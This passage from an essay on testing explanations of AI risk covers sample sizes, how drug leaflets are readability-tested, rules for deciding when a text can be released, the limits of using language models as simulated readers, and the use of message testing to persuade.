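n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise in errors from 20 to 30 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 people per group.

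| Wrong after the unrelated text | Wrong after the draft | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | About 1,090 |
| 20% | 30% | About 290 |
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |

Three groups of 290 make 870 people, more than most of the experiments described earlier had. Several of those experiments could have missed a harmful effect of this size.

Testing four questions, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, increases the risk that a harmless draft will seem to cause at least one error. If the answers to different questions were unrelated, that risk would be about 19 percent. The tester can name one question in advance as the most important, or require stronger evidence on each. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1.25 percent per question raises the number of participants needed from 290 to about 410 per group.

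After each answer, people should also rate how sure they are. A manager who wrongly thinks an instruction is enough is more likely to ask someone before giving an AI assistant access to the payroll if they aren't certain. Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy, as it may have done for people who watched the videos about language models. The tester should therefore count the people who are both wrong and sure, and treat an increase in that number as a warning even if the total number of errors hasn't changed.

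A second round of questions a month later would show what people remember. It matters most for a text that warns where a comparison fails, since readers may forget the warning before they forget the comparison. Some people won't come back, and if a quarter drop out, the tester has to start with about 390 per group to end up with 290. More people may also drop out of one group than another, and then the groups can no longer be compared fairly.

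Many people will hear the explanation from someone who has read it, and important parts can get lost in the retelling, as they did with the castle comparison for vaccines. A tester could ask readers to retell the text, then give each retelling to a new person and ask that person the transfer questions. If readers of the AI text answer the questions well but the people they tell conclude that AI systems want to harm them, the writer needs a sentence that is harder to distort.

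### What drug companies already do

Drug companies routinely test the leaflets that come with medicines before release. The European Union requires them to consult patients about the leaflets. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* describes the usual method. An interviewer gives each participant the leaflet and asks 12 to 15 questions about points that matter for safety. The participant has to find the information, often within two minutes, and answer in their own words. Companies usually test 10 people, revise the leaflet and test 10 more.

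For every question, 90 percent of participants should find the information, and 90 percent of those should understand it. This means 81 percent of all participants should do both, which regulators treat as 16 people out of 20. A good score on one question can't make up for a bad score on another.

A test with 20 people is enough to improve a leaflet but too small to show that it works. If 16 out of 20 get a question right, the true share of patients who would could be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. If only 70 percent of patients would understand a point, there is still about a 24 percent chance that at least 16 out of 20 will get it right and the leaflet will pass.

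The FDA, which sometimes requires companies to test the labels of nonprescription drugs, is stricter about the statistics. The company sets a target in advance for the share of people who must understand each important message, based on how dangerous a mistake would be. To pass, the whole 95 percent confidence interval for that share must lie above the target. If the target were 85 percent, 18 correct answers out of 20 would not be enough, because the interval would run from 68 to 99 percent. The study must also include people who have trouble reading.

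*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 710 people read a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Afterward, 98.2 percent understood that they should give the first dose, and 90.3 percent that they should call emergency services immediately, but only 81.1 percent understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help. In a smaller test of a birth control pill label, people did very well on nearly every message, but 11 percent missed the warning for women who had had a blood clot. The review argues that a label's pass mark should give more weight to the most dangerous mistakes.

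The naloxone result shows that people can know each fact and still fail to put them together. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (2018) similarly reports that people struggle to combine several criteria when deciding whether a drug is suitable for them. It also cautions that officials often add warnings without testing them, and that each new one may draw attention away from the others.

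A good score on these tests doesn't show that people can reason from what they have read. Both kinds of test require people to apply the information, but sometimes this only means finding the right line. One of the FDA's sample questions is about how many teaspoons to give an 8-year-old boy who weighs 52 pounds, and the answer is on the label. A leaflet for potassium iodide could pass if people found the sentence saying that the drug protects the thyroid, even if they thought that someone who has taken a tablet can safely go outside during a nuclear accident.

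The FDA's tests have no comparison group, so they can't show whether a label caused an error or corrected one. The agency also says the tests don't predict what people will do with the drug. In one study, 68 percent of people who used an acid reducer said the label had little or no influence on their decision.

These tests suit medicine leaflets because someone with a headache can take the leaflet out of the box and read it again, so being able to find the dose matters most. People will answer questions about AI from memory, in situations the writer never thought of, so tests of an AI risk explanation need transfer questions and a delay before readers answer them.

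### Setting the rule for release

Drug regulators set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and people testing explanations of other hazards should do the same. Otherwise, a writer who has spent months on a text will be tempted to decide that the question readers did worst on was badly worded.

Finding no significant increase in errors is not enough reason to release a draft. Suppose 20 percent of 290 people who read the unrelated text get a question wrong, compared with 22 percent of 290 people who read the draft. The difference isn't significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 percentage points fewer errors to 9 points more. Smaller studies have wider intervals, so a careless tester who recruited too few people would be more likely to pass a misleading draft.

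A better rule is to set the largest acceptable increase in errors and release the draft only if the whole interval lies below it. The draft in this example passes with a limit of 10 points but fails with a limit of 5. At the 5-point limit, a study would need about 1,000 people in each group to reliably clear a harmless draft. The limit should be lowest for the most harmful errors.

The draft also has to improve readers' understanding, not just avoid adding errors. For the AI text, the rule might require that more people answer the second question correctly than after reading the unrelated text, that no error increase by more than 5 points, and that the benefit last at least a month. If the draft fails, the writer can use the answers to "Why?" to revise it, and then has to test the new version on different people.

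### Language models as simulated readers

Instead of recruiting people to test an explanation, one can have a language model simulate a thousand readers in a few minutes, but researchers have had mixed results with such simulations. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated strongly with the real ones (r = 0.85). In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave language models detailed information about real individuals and compared the models' answers with the individuals' own in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones.

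The results are compatible, because an average is easier to predict than an individual. Predicting the average can help a tester who wants to know how a group will respond, but the low variation is a serious problem because many errors worth finding occur in only 10 or 20 percent of readers. A simulated audience whose members are too alike could miss those errors entirely.

Another reason for caution with hazard explanations is that an AI model imitating a homeowner has to set aside what it has learned about radon decay and make the mistakes homeowners actually make, rather than the ones experts expect of them. More capable models may be better at this, but they also have more knowledge to suppress. Experiments like the one by He, Shorrer and Xia show that a model's own choices can differ from people's, although the researchers asked the model to act for a user rather than imitate one.

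A tester can check how well a model predicts people's misunderstandings by recording its predictions before running a new test on people, then comparing the two. After a dozen such comparisons, the tester would know which errors the model predicts and which it misses. Checking whether the model reproduces the results of famous experiments wouldn't be enough, because its training data may include those results.

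Until then, simulated readers are most useful at the start of testing. A writer can ask a model for twenty ways to misunderstand a draft, discard the silly ones and add the rest to the list of errors to look for. A writer can also use a model to find test questions that give away their own answers. Neither use requires the model to predict accurately what percentage of readers will make each error. A release rule depends on those percentages, so the final test needs people.

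### Cost, urgency and disputed science

According to Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, communicators skip testing because they don't see the need for it, lack the expertise or won't pay. An online experiment costs a modest amount for a large organization. Paying 870 people $3 each for ten minutes would cost $2,610, although staff would cost more than that. A test on this scale would have taken a small part of the budget for the EPA's first radon guide.

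Expertise is harder to find. In Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe how the FDA built a staff of social scientists and a committee of outside advisers on risk communication. The agency later disbanded the staff, and by 2023 the committee had not met for about five years. Morgan and Fischhoff think the FDA might have communicated better during the COVID-19 pandemic if it had kept both.

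In an emergency, there may be no time for an experiment. After an AI system has broken into a hospital's computers, officials may have to explain what happened the same day. They could still read the statement to five people that afternoon, which would give them a 67 percent chance of finding a misunderstanding that 20 percent of the public would have. They could also test some wording in advance and fill in the details on the day, because most statements about an incident will need to cover a few of the same points, such as whether anyone intended the harm and what would stop it from happening again. For AI, they would have to repeat the tests from time to time, because both the systems and what people believe about them change quickly.

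Testing is harder when experts disagree about the correct answers, as AI researchers often do. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend consulting experts with opposing views on contested subjects. For a text about AI, experts from each side could answer the transfer questions separately before the test. The tester would score only the questions on which they agree. The tester could use the others to check whether readers understand what each side thinks and why, which a text can explain without taking sides. Showing drafts to readers can settle disputes about wording but not about how AI systems behave.

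### Testing as a tool of persuasion

Experiments can be used to find the clearest explanation or the most effective way to mislead people. Political campaigns test their messages to win votes, and *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a large archive of these tests. An AI company could use the same method to find the reassurance that best prevents questions, and a campaign group could use it to find the most alarming story. If either measured only how much the text changed people's opinions, it might choose a version that left readers with a worse understanding of how the harm happens.

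Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin think persuasion may be justified when an action is right for everybody, such as leaving a flood zone during a mandatory evacuation. Whether to buy flood insurance depends on what a person values and can afford, so people need information to decide for themselves. Some advice about AI is like the evacuation order, because hardly anyone benefits from, for example, giving an untested assistant the power to delete hospital records. But informed people disagree about whether to slow down the development of AI, and writers shouldn't try to answer that question for readers who take the text for a neutral explanation.

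A sponsor can make misuse harder by publishing the questions and the release rule before the test, and all the results afterward. It could also let its critics write some of the questions. An AI company would then have to check whether its readers think a system that passed its tests is safe everywhere. A campaign group would have to check whether its readers want to ban an assistant that only suggests wording for letters.
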